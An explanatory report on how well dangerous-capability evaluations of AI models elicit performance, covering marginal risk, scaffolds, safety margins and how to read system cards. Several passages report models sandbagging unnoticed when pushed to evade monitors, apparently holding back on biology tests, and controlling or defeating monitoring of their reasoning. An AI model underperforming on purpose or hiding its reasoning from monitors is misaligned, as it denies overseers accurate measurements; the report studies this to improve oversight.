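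The risk a model adds depends heavily on which existing tools it is compared with. Suppose a novice has a 0.6% chance of completing an attack with the internet alone, 1.8% with an open-weight model that is already public, and 2.0% with a new one. The new model adds 0.2 percentage points over the existing model but 1.4 over the internet. If two developers released models like the new one in the same week, each could truthfully claim that its model added nothing to the risk from the other, even though both would help an attacker far more than a search engine does. Small additions can also build up over successive releases, as Wallace and colleagues warned when they compared gpt-oss with its rivals.

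Existing tools may also become less available. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model, making it harder for attackers to misuse. But if another company has already published the weights of an equally capable model because it seemed to add nothing to what attackers could already do, they can use that model instead.

Small trials make it too easy to conclude that the added risk is negligible. A trial with a handful of people will usually find no significant difference, even if one model helps much more than the other. Beam's trial, for example, could not show on its own that Beam was no more dangerous than Kimi K3. A developer who wants to make that claim should report the largest difference consistent with the data. Hong and colleagues did this when they compared models against the internet, and their upper limit was a factor of 2.62 for a typical task.

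The marginal comparison is the right way to estimate what one release would change, as long as the evaluator elicits both models' capabilities equally well. To judge whether the total risk has become unacceptable, evaluators also need the absolute figure, such as the 2.0% in the example, and the comparison with a world in which attackers have only the internet.

### Causes of error and how to spot them

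| Cause of error | Effect on the estimate | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scaffold, small budget or too little training | Too low | The score keeps rising as evaluators improve the setup |
| Participants use the model badly | Uplift too low | The model alone beats people who have its help |
| The trial used old models | Uplift too low for current models | Newer models avoid the mistakes in the trial's transcripts |
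| Very few participants finish | Uncertain in either direction, and easy to misread as no effect | A wide interval; one or two more successes would change the result |
| Memorised or leaked answers | Too high | The score drops on new, unpublished questions; transcripts show the model looking up solutions |
| No defenders | Too high for live targets | The score drops when defenders can detect and block the agent |
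| Feedback the attacker would not get | Too high | The score drops when the attacker must pick the right answer unaided |
| A budget no attacker would pay | Too high for that attacker | The cost per success exceeds what the attacker has or could gain |
| Proxy task leaves out practical work | Too high | People with the model do well on paper but little better in the laboratory |
| The trial supplies materials and equipment | Chance of success too high | Participants never have to obtain or set up anything themselves |
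| Control group lacks tools that attackers have | Uplift too high | The gain shrinks when the control group gets better sources or an existing model |
| Evaluators elicit the new model better than the existing one | Added risk too high | The gap narrows when both models get the same preparation |

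## Allowing for methods found after the test

A score that matches what attackers can do today may be too low a year from now, even if the developer doesn't change the model. In the earlier notation, *E*, the set of methods the evaluator tried, stays fixed after the test, but *A*, the set open to the attacker, grows as people publish new methods, which can raise the reachable score above the measured one.

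### How an unchanged model becomes more useful

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "post-training enhancements" for techniques that improve a model after its initial training. It sorts them into five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning produces an altered copy of the model, but the attacker still starts from the model the developer released.

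The other kinds can work without any change to the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an agent as a model inside a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control flow. Improving the scaffold leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give the example of a coding agent held up by a software test that fails unpredictably. If the agent writes a small script that runs the test in isolation, it can check repairs that it could not check before.

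A tool can also make a new kind of task possible. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers connected copies of GPT-4 to web search and a liquid-handling robot. Given a one-line request to make ibuprofen, the system could look up the chemistry, plan a procedure and write code for the robot. A test of GPT-4 in a chat window would not have included any of this. Falling prices also let poorer attackers afford larger token budgets.

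### Measuring the gains in training computation

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a programming test may represent very different improvements. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues asked how much more training computation would have had the same effect:

1. Train a model with computation *C* and measure its score without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score.
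3. Estimate the computation *C′* that a model of the same kind would need to reach the new score without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C* to get the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems, and a better prompt raises that to 50%. If the model would have needed five times as much training compute to reach 50% with the old prompt, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

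One real example is LATS, a scaffold that lets a model explore several courses of action and return to the most promising. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so LATS improved performance on this test by more than a tenfold increase in training computation did.

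| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of original training) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| LATS scaffold | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
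| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on two easier tests, over 67 on two harder ones | About 10% | 1 |

Most of the surveyed enhancements had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many people who can't afford to train a leading model could therefore still improve one.

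The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the measure can give very large gains on tests where extra training barely raises scores. If scores rise by *g* points for every tenfold increase in training, an enhancement that adds *d* points has a gain of 10^(*d*/*g*). On one question-answering test, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points, and LATS beat an older scaffold by 39. With *g* = 15 and *d* = 39, the gain is about 400. If GPT-4 had been only 5 points better, the gain would have been about 60 million. Davidson and colleagues considered even the 400 very uncertain because it relied on two data points.

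They also suspected that combining several enhancements gives less than the product of their separate gains, but had too little data to tell. In a follow-up for SaferAI's work on risk assessment, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast such gains build up over time. They concluded that the data were insufficient and called for experiments on how enhancements combine and on tests of dangerous capabilities.

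### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that measured the gains directly. It collected 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, server repairs and research questions, and did not use them when building its agents.

METR first tested the raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. In a basic scaffold that could run only Bash and Python commands, it solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points). OpenAI's June 2023 version solved 30% (±6) in the same scaffold. METR then improved the scaffold for that version, adding web browsing, file editing and other tools. It also had the agent propose eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. These changes raised the score to 38% (±6).

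OpenAI's post-training (further training) had added about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold, but it changed the model's weights. Only the rise from 30% to 38% measures the effect of new methods on an unchanged model, and it was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two percentages were independent, the gain would be 8 points, give or take about 8.5, so the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 16 points.

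METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, it is hard to make the model dramatically more capable. But METR's limited methods and access could also explain the results. It could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and it did not try obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Its tasks also did not specifically test dangerous capabilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement. METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

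Some of its figures may also have been too high. METR chose some tasks because a related model could solve them, and spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

### What later evidence adds

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) provides the best later support for METR's conclusion. Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat METR's general scaffolds, even though Anthropic and OpenAI built them for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of samples, which is practically a tie. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result.

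The comparison is limited because METR ran these products without a user, while people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 sometimes ended its work by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. METR also thought that small changes to the prompts might have helped moderately. The result is good evidence that replacing one competent general scaffold with another adds little, but it doesn't cover a scaffold built for a particular kind of attack.

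A new scaffold can even worsen a model's performance. In METR's 2024 experiment, two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) found that several coding models did better with no scaffold than with one limited to ten steps. One of them needed a 75-step limit to do as well with the scaffold as without it.

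Other results favour the view that METR missed something. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five human-designed scaffolds on software problems, using the same model throughout. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, and the other four solved 37 that it missed, which is 20% of the 184 solved in total. Only 52 problems were solved by all five. The combined total matters more than the best scaffold's score for an attacker who can try several scaffolds on one target. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because five attempts with one scaffold would probably also solve more problems than a single attempt.

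*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that a small change to the prompt of an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol improved its results beyond the environment that inspired the change. The improved agent also used more tokens, and the results do not show whether the gain came from better procedures, more computation or both.

METR's conclusion holds up fairly well for general scaffolds on ordinary software work, but it is much less secure for specialised tasks and larger token budgets. It also gives little reassurance about open weights, because an attacker who has them can also train the model further. If OpenAI had tested and published only the raw GPT-4, its test would have missed about 25 points that later training could add.

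Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but did not run, an experiment that would help settle whether scaffolds extend what a model can do. Researchers would keep one model fixed and give it a series of scaffolds, first with no tools, then with the ability to run tests, then to search code, and finally to write and keep its own tools. At each stage they would count the tasks the model solved at least once in many attempts. If the count stayed flat, these scaffolds would not be extending the model's abilities. Nobody has reported running this experiment.

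### Cases in which the model stayed the same

Unless both tests used the same model, a later success does not show that the first test lacked a method. A shared product name does not guarantee that the model is the same, since OpenAI updated GPT-4 between March and June 2023 without renaming it. METR similarly left GPT-4 Turbo out of its experiment because it probably had a different base model.

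The most relevant case for misuse is Project Naptime, which greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on buffer overflows by giving it a new scaffold. The LATS result also came late, after GPT-4 had replaced GPT-3.5 as OpenAI's leading model, but it is less certain that the scores people compare all came from the same version of GPT-3.5. The GPT-5.6 Sol study ran both prompts on one model, so an update cannot explain the gain, but its tasks were unrelated to misuse.

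These cases show that new methods can produce large gains, but none involves a model that passed a thorough misuse test and later proved dangerous.

### Setting a safety margin

A safety margin is the gap a developer keeps between a measured score and a threshold to allow for error and later improvement. In its protocol for testing autonomous systems, METR recommends adjusting the score for expected improvements before comparing it with the threshold.

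Suppose evaluators measure a score of 38% for a new model, with a sampling error of 6 points, and expect later methods to add 8 points. The adjusted score is 38 + 6 + 8 = 52%. A developer with a threshold of 50% cannot claim that the model will stay below it, even though the measured score is 12 points below the threshold.

The developer could run more tasks, but it would be more useful to spend some of the money on trying better methods now, because this would replace part of the guess about later methods with a measurement. Four times as many tasks would roughly halve the sampling error and lower the adjusted score to 49%. The claim would then depend on the 8 points added for later methods, which is the least reliable number in the sum. If that figure came from METR's GPT-4 experiment, the true gain could be twice as large, which would put the adjusted score at 57% even with the extra tasks.

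METR suggests that a developer whose model crosses an early threshold should often delay and build better tests before taking expensive precautions. It also warns that developers under pressure might design the new tests to get the answer they want.

Developers have found it hard to choose a number for the margin. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a sixfold buffer, measured in training computation, according to the policy's changelog. A single good enhancement could have used up most of that buffer, by Davidson and colleagues' estimates. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further research would affect a model's performance. It said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

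A developer can also build the margin into the scoring. Davidson and colleagues describe how Anthropic, in its 2023 tests, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as met once the model passed half the tasks. This is easy to apply, but it doesn't help with a task the model never completes until somebody gives it the right tool.

OpenAI calls the result of one round of elicitation a lower bound and promises to account for the uncertainty, but it doesn't say by how much. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole purpose of these tests is to find an upper bound. OpenAI is right that a test by itself can establish only a lower bound. But ruling out a capability requires an upper estimate, so a developer that claims to have ruled one out should say how much it added to the measured score and why.

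METR did something similar in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It extended the trend in time horizons by six months on aggressive assumptions and found that the risk would still be low, though it could not rule out a break in the trend. The six months allowed for new models as well as new methods, and the report assessed risks from autonomous AI rather than misuse.

### When to test again

A developer that tests more often needs a smaller margin each time. METR's four scaffolds roughly tracked a year of its own work, so 8 points is a plausible margin for one year. If progress were steady, six months would need only 4 points, and the adjusted score in the first example would be 48%. The developer could then classify the model as below the threshold, provided it repeated the test after six months and could still act on the result.

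Some events should prompt a new test sooner. When somebody publishes a much better scaffold, evaluators can start with the tasks the model previously failed, since the old successes still count. When prices fall, they may not need new runs if the original capability curve already covers the newly affordable budgets. They should test before new access, such as a fine-tuning service, becomes available. Testing at fixed intervals is still useful as a backstop, because nobody notices every new method when it appears.

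Current frameworks cover these events unevenly. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that most reassessments follow training, and cite Google DeepMind's framework, which ties them to the end of a post-training run. Someone could then greatly improve a scaffold without triggering a reassessment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework partly addresses this gap by covering any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier. OpenAI also says it monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", which leaves the timing to the company.

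Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also criticise Anthropic's October 2024 rule, which called for reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation or six months of accumulated enhancements. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models, including older ones, every three to six months. The reports must give evaluation results for each model, but the policy does not explicitly require new tests with the latest methods, so a report could repeat an old score.

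### Why open weights leave no second chance

Davidson and colleagues argue that developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor how people use a model and respond to what they find. They can do this only while they control every copy of the weights. For an open-weight model, the buffer at release has to allow for everything the research community may discover while people still use it.

If later methods added 8 points every year, they would add 24 over three years, and the adjusted score in the example would be 38 + 6 + 24 = 68%. This is probably too high if the easiest improvements come first. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that gains on a score with a fixed maximum must eventually shrink towards zero, and they assume that every model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. But nobody knows where that ceiling is for a given model, and fine-tuning can raise it. Newer open-weight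 models may also overtake the old model, which would reduce the harm the old model adds, but its developer cannot know at release how soon that will happen.

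## Judging whether a published evaluation elicited enough

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Government institutes and private testing groups also publish reports on some of these models. Readers can rarely repeat the tests because they lack the helpful-only model and often the test questions, so they have to judge the elicitation from the published descriptions.

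It helps to find the evaluation's conclusion first. When a developer concedes that a model has a dangerous capability and adds the matching safeguards, it matters less if the tests fell somewhat short of the model's best performance. The questions below matter most when the developer makes a rule-out argument.

### Twelve questions for a reader

1. Which version of the model did the evaluators test? They should name the exact version and say whether it is the one people can use. In August 2026, the name GPT-5.6 Sol covered two versions, because ChatGPT got an update while Codex, the company's coding product, kept the July model. OpenAI told them apart by month in its system card. By contrast, its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

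2. Which safeguards were still active? Ideally, the evaluators used a helpful-only version with the classifiers off and reported any refusals that remained. Readers should set aside tests of the safeguards themselves. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones, which gives no indication of how much it could help if it complied.

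3. What tools did the model have? The list should include internet access, and the evaluators should explain the absence of any tool the attacker would have. If they kept the model offline for safety, they should say what they supplied instead.

4. What scaffold did it run in? A reader needs enough detail to compare it with the best public scaffolds, and needs to know whether the evaluators tuned it on separate tasks.

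5. How much could each attempt spend? The answer should be in tokens, time or money, with the share of runs that reached the limit. Six days after publishing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company corrected one stated limit from a million tokens to an unlimited budget.

6. How many attempts did the model get, and what counted as success? According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol had had the same independent chance on every task, four attempts would have solved 1 − 0.441⁴, or about 96%. Sol was evidently failing many of the same tasks each time, which a single-attempt score would not reveal.

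7. Was the score still rising at the limit? The evaluators should give scores at several budgets. If the curve was still rising, they should estimate what the attacker's budget would add.

8. What did the evaluators do about failed runs? A good report has a count of failures by cause, along the lines of METR's sorting, and says which ones the evaluators repaired. If a model did the grading, someone should have checked it against experts. Business Standard reports a warning from Anthropic that such graders can overlook harmful information and favour longer answers.

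9. Did anyone train the model for the dangerous task? If so, the report should describe the kind of training and the gain. If not, the developer should explain why the attacker could not do it either.

10. How did the evaluators check for sandbagging? The strongest answer is that they trained the model on a few good demonstrations and reported what happened to the score. Monitoring alone is weaker evidence. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed it to evade them.

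11. What score would have changed the conclusion? The developer should have chosen it before the test, given a reason and kept to it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that Anthropic narrowed its description of the danger from novel weapons. It had covered significant help to threat actors in general, and now covers only a model that can replace scarce, world-leading specialists. That is harder to reach, and Anthropic's system card called the change a clarification.

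12. Did anyone outside the company try to get a higher score? The report should name them and give their time, their access and their results, including any that beat the developer's own.

Few reports will answer all twelve questions. Missing answers matter less when the score is far below the threshold, since a model that solves 2% of the tasks could double its score and still be far below a threshold of 60%. But a reader who has no answer to question 11 cannot compare the score with the threshold. Even a wide margin can disappear under a better setup if the first one was minimal enough, as Project Naptime showed with GPT-4 Turbo.

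### The 2025 critique

A 2025 critique argued that the companies' evaluation reports mostly did not support their claims of safety. Its main complaint, which concerns question 11, was that the companies published scores, often high ones, and then concluded that the model was not dangerous without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in biology and related fields because the model did not reliably help with the hardest stages of making a weapon. The company mentioned red-teaming but gave results only for six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger. In cybersecurity, the scores were low enough to fit the company's conclusion, but it still did not state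 its thresholds.

Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below its level of concern for biological weapons. It listed thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests it based the decision on. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities, so a somewhat weaker model might have them too.

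Anthropic's reasoning about hacking was also hard to follow. On one key set of tests, it reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three simulated networks. Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic said it had ruled out a dangerous capability. OpenAI similarly argued that its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges, but it did not say what score would have been enough. Its Deep Research agent had solved 70% of them without internet access.

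The critique also found signs of poor elicitation, including missing tools, models that gave up early and answers in the wrong format. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks, exceeding Anthropic's score for that model by ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

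These examples show that large gaps occurred, but the critic hand-picked them and said that public information did not allow a systematic study. The last two also concern AI research, where allowing several attempts is more realistic than for a novice in biology. A conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is bad, and the critic accepted that the model Meta tested in CyberSecEval 2 had no dangerous hacking ability, although Meta's tests had not shown this.

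### Which complaints later reports have met

Google now publishes far more than it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose six-page model card an AI governance expert called "meager", Fortune reported in 2025. For Gemini 4 Argon, released in autumn 2026, Google published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report. It had also begun to explain its reasoning. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind described its cyber assessment as a study of how far the model could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack.

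The complaint about unexplained scores recurs in *Gemini 4 Argon*, where the same blogger, thezvi, praises the length of the new report but says he often could not tell what its scores meant. He also complains that Google switched between two older models for comparisons, so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example concerns flattery of users, which has little to do with misuse.

Developers have also become more willing to concede that a model may be dangerous. Google says it cannot rule out that Argon, without mitigations, is approaching its first thresholds for help with cyberattacks and for dangerous biological information. *Path to Astra* set out OpenAI's conditions for Critical cyber capability two days before the company began releasing Astra. Concessions like these need less support than the claims of 2025 did. But developers still make rule-out arguments, now about a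 higher capability level. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, at High but not Critical in biology, so the twelve questions now apply to the claim that it is not Critical.

Anthropic still argues by comparison with its other models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens the summary of risk tests by saying that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 makes a similar point about that model. The comparison is reasonable if Anthropic tested the stronger model well and both models have equally good safeguards. But Anthropic gives its Fable models extra safeguards against dangerous biology and hacking tasks, and a weaker model without them could be more useful to an attacker. A model that is weaker overall may also be better at one dangerous task.

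### Three developers' disclosures

The table compares disclosures about Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's two Astra models. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June with fewer safeguards than its twin, Fable 5. The sources include Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November card. The table covers only a selection of the disclosures, so a developer may have disclosed an item that is missing from it.

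| Developer | Biology | Cyber | Refusals and sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2: slightly lower scores on tests for the High threshold and slightly higher on those for Critical; results from two outside groups and two experts | GPT-6: scores without production safeguards, for one and for four attempts on SRE-Bench; a test on recent flaws; expert-led attacks. GPT-6.2: results from AISI and Irregular | GPT-6: could sandbag unnoticed when pushed to evade monitors. GPT-6.2: more signs of recognising tests |
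| Google | Separate sections on the threat model, thresholds, fixed question sets and outside tests | Finding stated for the model without mitigations | A section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance within the biology and weapons chapter |
| Anthropic | Judged able to help with known weapons but below the threshold for novel ones; credits an outside group's contribution to a virology test | Exploit scores far above Opus 4.8 and modestly above Mythos Preview | One model in two forms, with different levels of safeguards |

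OpenAI's cyber results for GPT-6 Astra hold up well against the questions. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. "Without production safeguards" might mean only that the filters were off, but refusals can't have lowered a score of 100%. OpenAI also tested Astra on flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Its knowledge ended in April, so it is unlikely to have memorised them.

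The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra are much harder to interpret. OpenAI's own tests showed little change from GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. In thezvi's view, the best explanation is that the model detected it was being tested and held back.

That is possible, but the testers may have used different tasks or elicited the model differently. OpenAI also adjusted the model's refusals for high-risk requests, which could have lowered some scores if those tests used the adjusted version. The answers to questions 2 and 10 would help distinguish these explanations. Without those answers, the flat scores only weakly support a claim that the model is below Critical.

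The general section on elicitation in Google's safety report starts on page 18 and is about a page long. That is enough space to describe an approach but not to give the tools, budget and attempts behind every test, so a reader should look for those details in the chapters on each danger.

System cards also go out of date quickly. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon to subscribers a couple of weeks after its predecessor, Argon, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. Anyone who uses one of the new models has to start again at question 1.

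### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators can learn only as much about a model as their access allows. Those who test it shortly before release may have a few weeks, while a skilled criminal group could spend months. Developers are short of time too, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on evaluation integrity under time pressure.

The model may also change after outside evaluators finish testing it. Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim. Capability scores have the same problem if the developer trains the model further after the test.

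Evaluators without a helpful-only version of the model may lose much of their time to refusals, and those without fine-tuning access also can't run the most reliable known check for sandbagging.

Access to the model's reasoning text helps evaluators see why it failed. If they see only a summary or the final answer, a model's decision to stop trying can look like a lack of ability. Even the full text is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to thezvi, Argon can also often defeat monitoring of its reasoning, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. An evaluator might therefore trust the reasoning behind a success on a hard task more than the reasoning behind a failure, since the model may have intended to perform poorly.

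If outside testers with less access fairly outscore the developer on the same tasks, the developer under-elicited the model. If they score lower, their restricted access may be the reason. A statement such as "external testers found no significant risk" therefore adds little unless the report describes the access and resources the testers had.

### Why developers withhold details

The strongest reason to withhold details is that an attacker could use the same method that elicits a dangerous capability to misuse the model. Copying a good scaffold or training set could save the attacker months of work. This was OpenAI's reason for withholding details in the case of gpt-oss.

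Published test questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, recommends keeping evaluation materials secure to make them harder for developers to game.

Commercial secrecy is another reason for withholding details, and thezvi uses it to explain Google's vagueness about its safeguards. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google also cites security when it withholds details of its training data, because those details could help people poison the data.

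These reasons apply to some of the twelve questions much more than to others. Prompts, scaffold code and training data could help an attacker directly. An attacker would probably not benefit from knowing the version tested, the number of attempts, the token budget or how many runs failed because of a bug. The threshold is hardly more sensitive than these details once the developer has published the score. A developer that leaves them out for security reasons should explain the danger.

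A developer can let outside evaluators inspect the sensitive material in confidence and publish their judgement. Song and colleagues call for secure facilities where outsiders could test models thoroughly without exposing the developer's intellectual property or risking theft of the model. Confidential review works only if the developer shares the information the judgement depends on, but OpenAI withheld its biology thresholds from METR in the gpt-oss review.

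## What better elicitation would change in risk decisions

Better elicitation helps a test catch more dangerous models, so a developer can put more trust in a negative result (a score below the threshold), though this matters much more for some models than for others.

### How much a negative result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model exceeds a threshold, and its test wrongly flags 5% of models below the threshold. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be above it and 700 below.

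If the evaluators elicit poorly and catch only 60% of the dangerous models, 120 of the 300 get a negative result, along with 665 of the 700 safe ones. A model with a negative result then has a 120 in 785 chance of being dangerous, or about 15%. If better elicitation raises the catch rate to 95%, only 15 dangerous models get a negative result, and the chance falls to 15 in 680, or about 2%.

In general, if *p* is the estimate before the test, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-positive rate:

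chance of danger after a negative result = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The estimate before the test matters as much as the test itself.

| Chance of danger before the test | After a negative result, 60% catch rate | After a negative result, 95% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 15% | 2% |
| 70% | 50% | 11% |

Suppose the developer will leave out extra safeguards only if the chance of danger is below 5%. For a model that starts at 5%, the weak test is good enough. A model that starts at 70% needs the safeguards even after a negative result on the better test. Better elicitation changes the decision only for the model that starts at 30%.

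Nobody knows the catch rate of a real test. Experiments with password-locked models give some idea of it, but only for the kinds of hidden ability that researchers know how to plant. The rate also depends on the attacker. A test might catch nearly every model that would help a novice but miss many that would help a state with a stolen copy, so a single negative result can be strong evidence that a model wouldn't help the novice and still be weak evidence that it wouldn't help the state.

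A second test helps if it uses different methods from the first. Two independent tests that each catch 60% of dangerous models would together miss 16%, and two negative results would lower the 30% estimate to about 7%. If both tests use the same poor scaffold, they will mostly miss the same models, and the second result will add very little information.

Some ways of catching more dangerous models also flag more safe ones. If the better test had a false-positive rate of 20% instead of 5%, a model that tested negative would still have only about a 3% chance of being dangerous. But the test would flag 140 of the 700 safe models instead of 35, and the chance that a flagged model was dangerous would fall from 89% to 67%.

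### What a developer could do differently

The benefit of a better test depends on what the developer would have done with the weak one. A developer that trusted the weak test's negative results would release 120 dangerous models without extra safeguards, and the better test reduces that to 15. A more cautious developer would put extra safeguards on all 1,000 models. For that developer, the better test mainly helps users, because the developer can lift these restrictions from 665 safe models, but it would also lift them from 15 dangerous ones.

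Restrictions can disrupt legitimate users' work. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it warned that the safeguards might mistake ordinary activity for misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), this could affect work unrelated to cybersecurity, and a flagged task would stop if the customer was using the API. This disruption may be justified for a model with Astra's abilities, but it would be unnecessary for a model that only seemed dangerous because nobody had tested it well.

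Song and colleagues expect better measurement to reduce the need for large safety margins. Better measurement would reduce only the part of the margin that covers errors in today's test. A developer still has to allow for elicitation methods that people discover later.

Better elicitation could also help a developer decide whose access to restrict. If evaluators test a model with both a novice's methods and an expert's, they may find that only the expert's methods produce dangerous help. The developer could then vet users who want the expert features, without vetting most customers. OpenAI already does something like this with Astra, which refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to vetted partners and sells the same model to the public, with more safeguards, as Fable 5.

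Better elicitation might also give a developer more warning, because what a skilled team can get from a model today may be close to what ordinary users get from the next one. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can rely on such warnings. The weaker "precursor" abilities that developers hope to see first could appear at the same time as the dangerous ones, and a single improvement in elicitation could suddenly raise both. Better elicitation can still show that a model already has a dangerous ability, which would give the developer time to act if it tests during training and not just before release.

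Comparisons between models would be fairer if evaluators elicited each one's capabilities equally well. On some of its biology tests, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, to avoid underestimating the model. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and its adjusted scores jumped. OpenAI attributes most of the increase to safety training, so a reader who compared the adjusted scores could mistake a more cautious model for a more capable one. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra, it instead excluded refused questions from the calculation. Testing helpful-only versions of all the models would largely avoid the problem.

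### How OpenAI has decided under doubt

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models had been close to the High threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to cross it.

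The test results alone would have supported a more relaxed decision. No model that OpenAI tested reached the experts' consensus score of 80% on Tacit Knowledge, and all scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA. OpenAI had used a helpful-only version and tried various prompts and scaffolds, but the testing had obvious gaps. The agent apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it, and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long series of searches and other steps. Its scores on the affected questions fell below those of o3, an older model. Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with the agent and found it weaker on tasks that required it to act, possibly because of technical glitches.

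OpenAI was right not to put much weight on these low scores. In the table's terms, its estimate before the test was high and the test's catch rate was doubtful. Better elicitation could have fixed the glitches, but it would not have shown whether a novice could do the laboratory work, which was a large part of the uncertainty.

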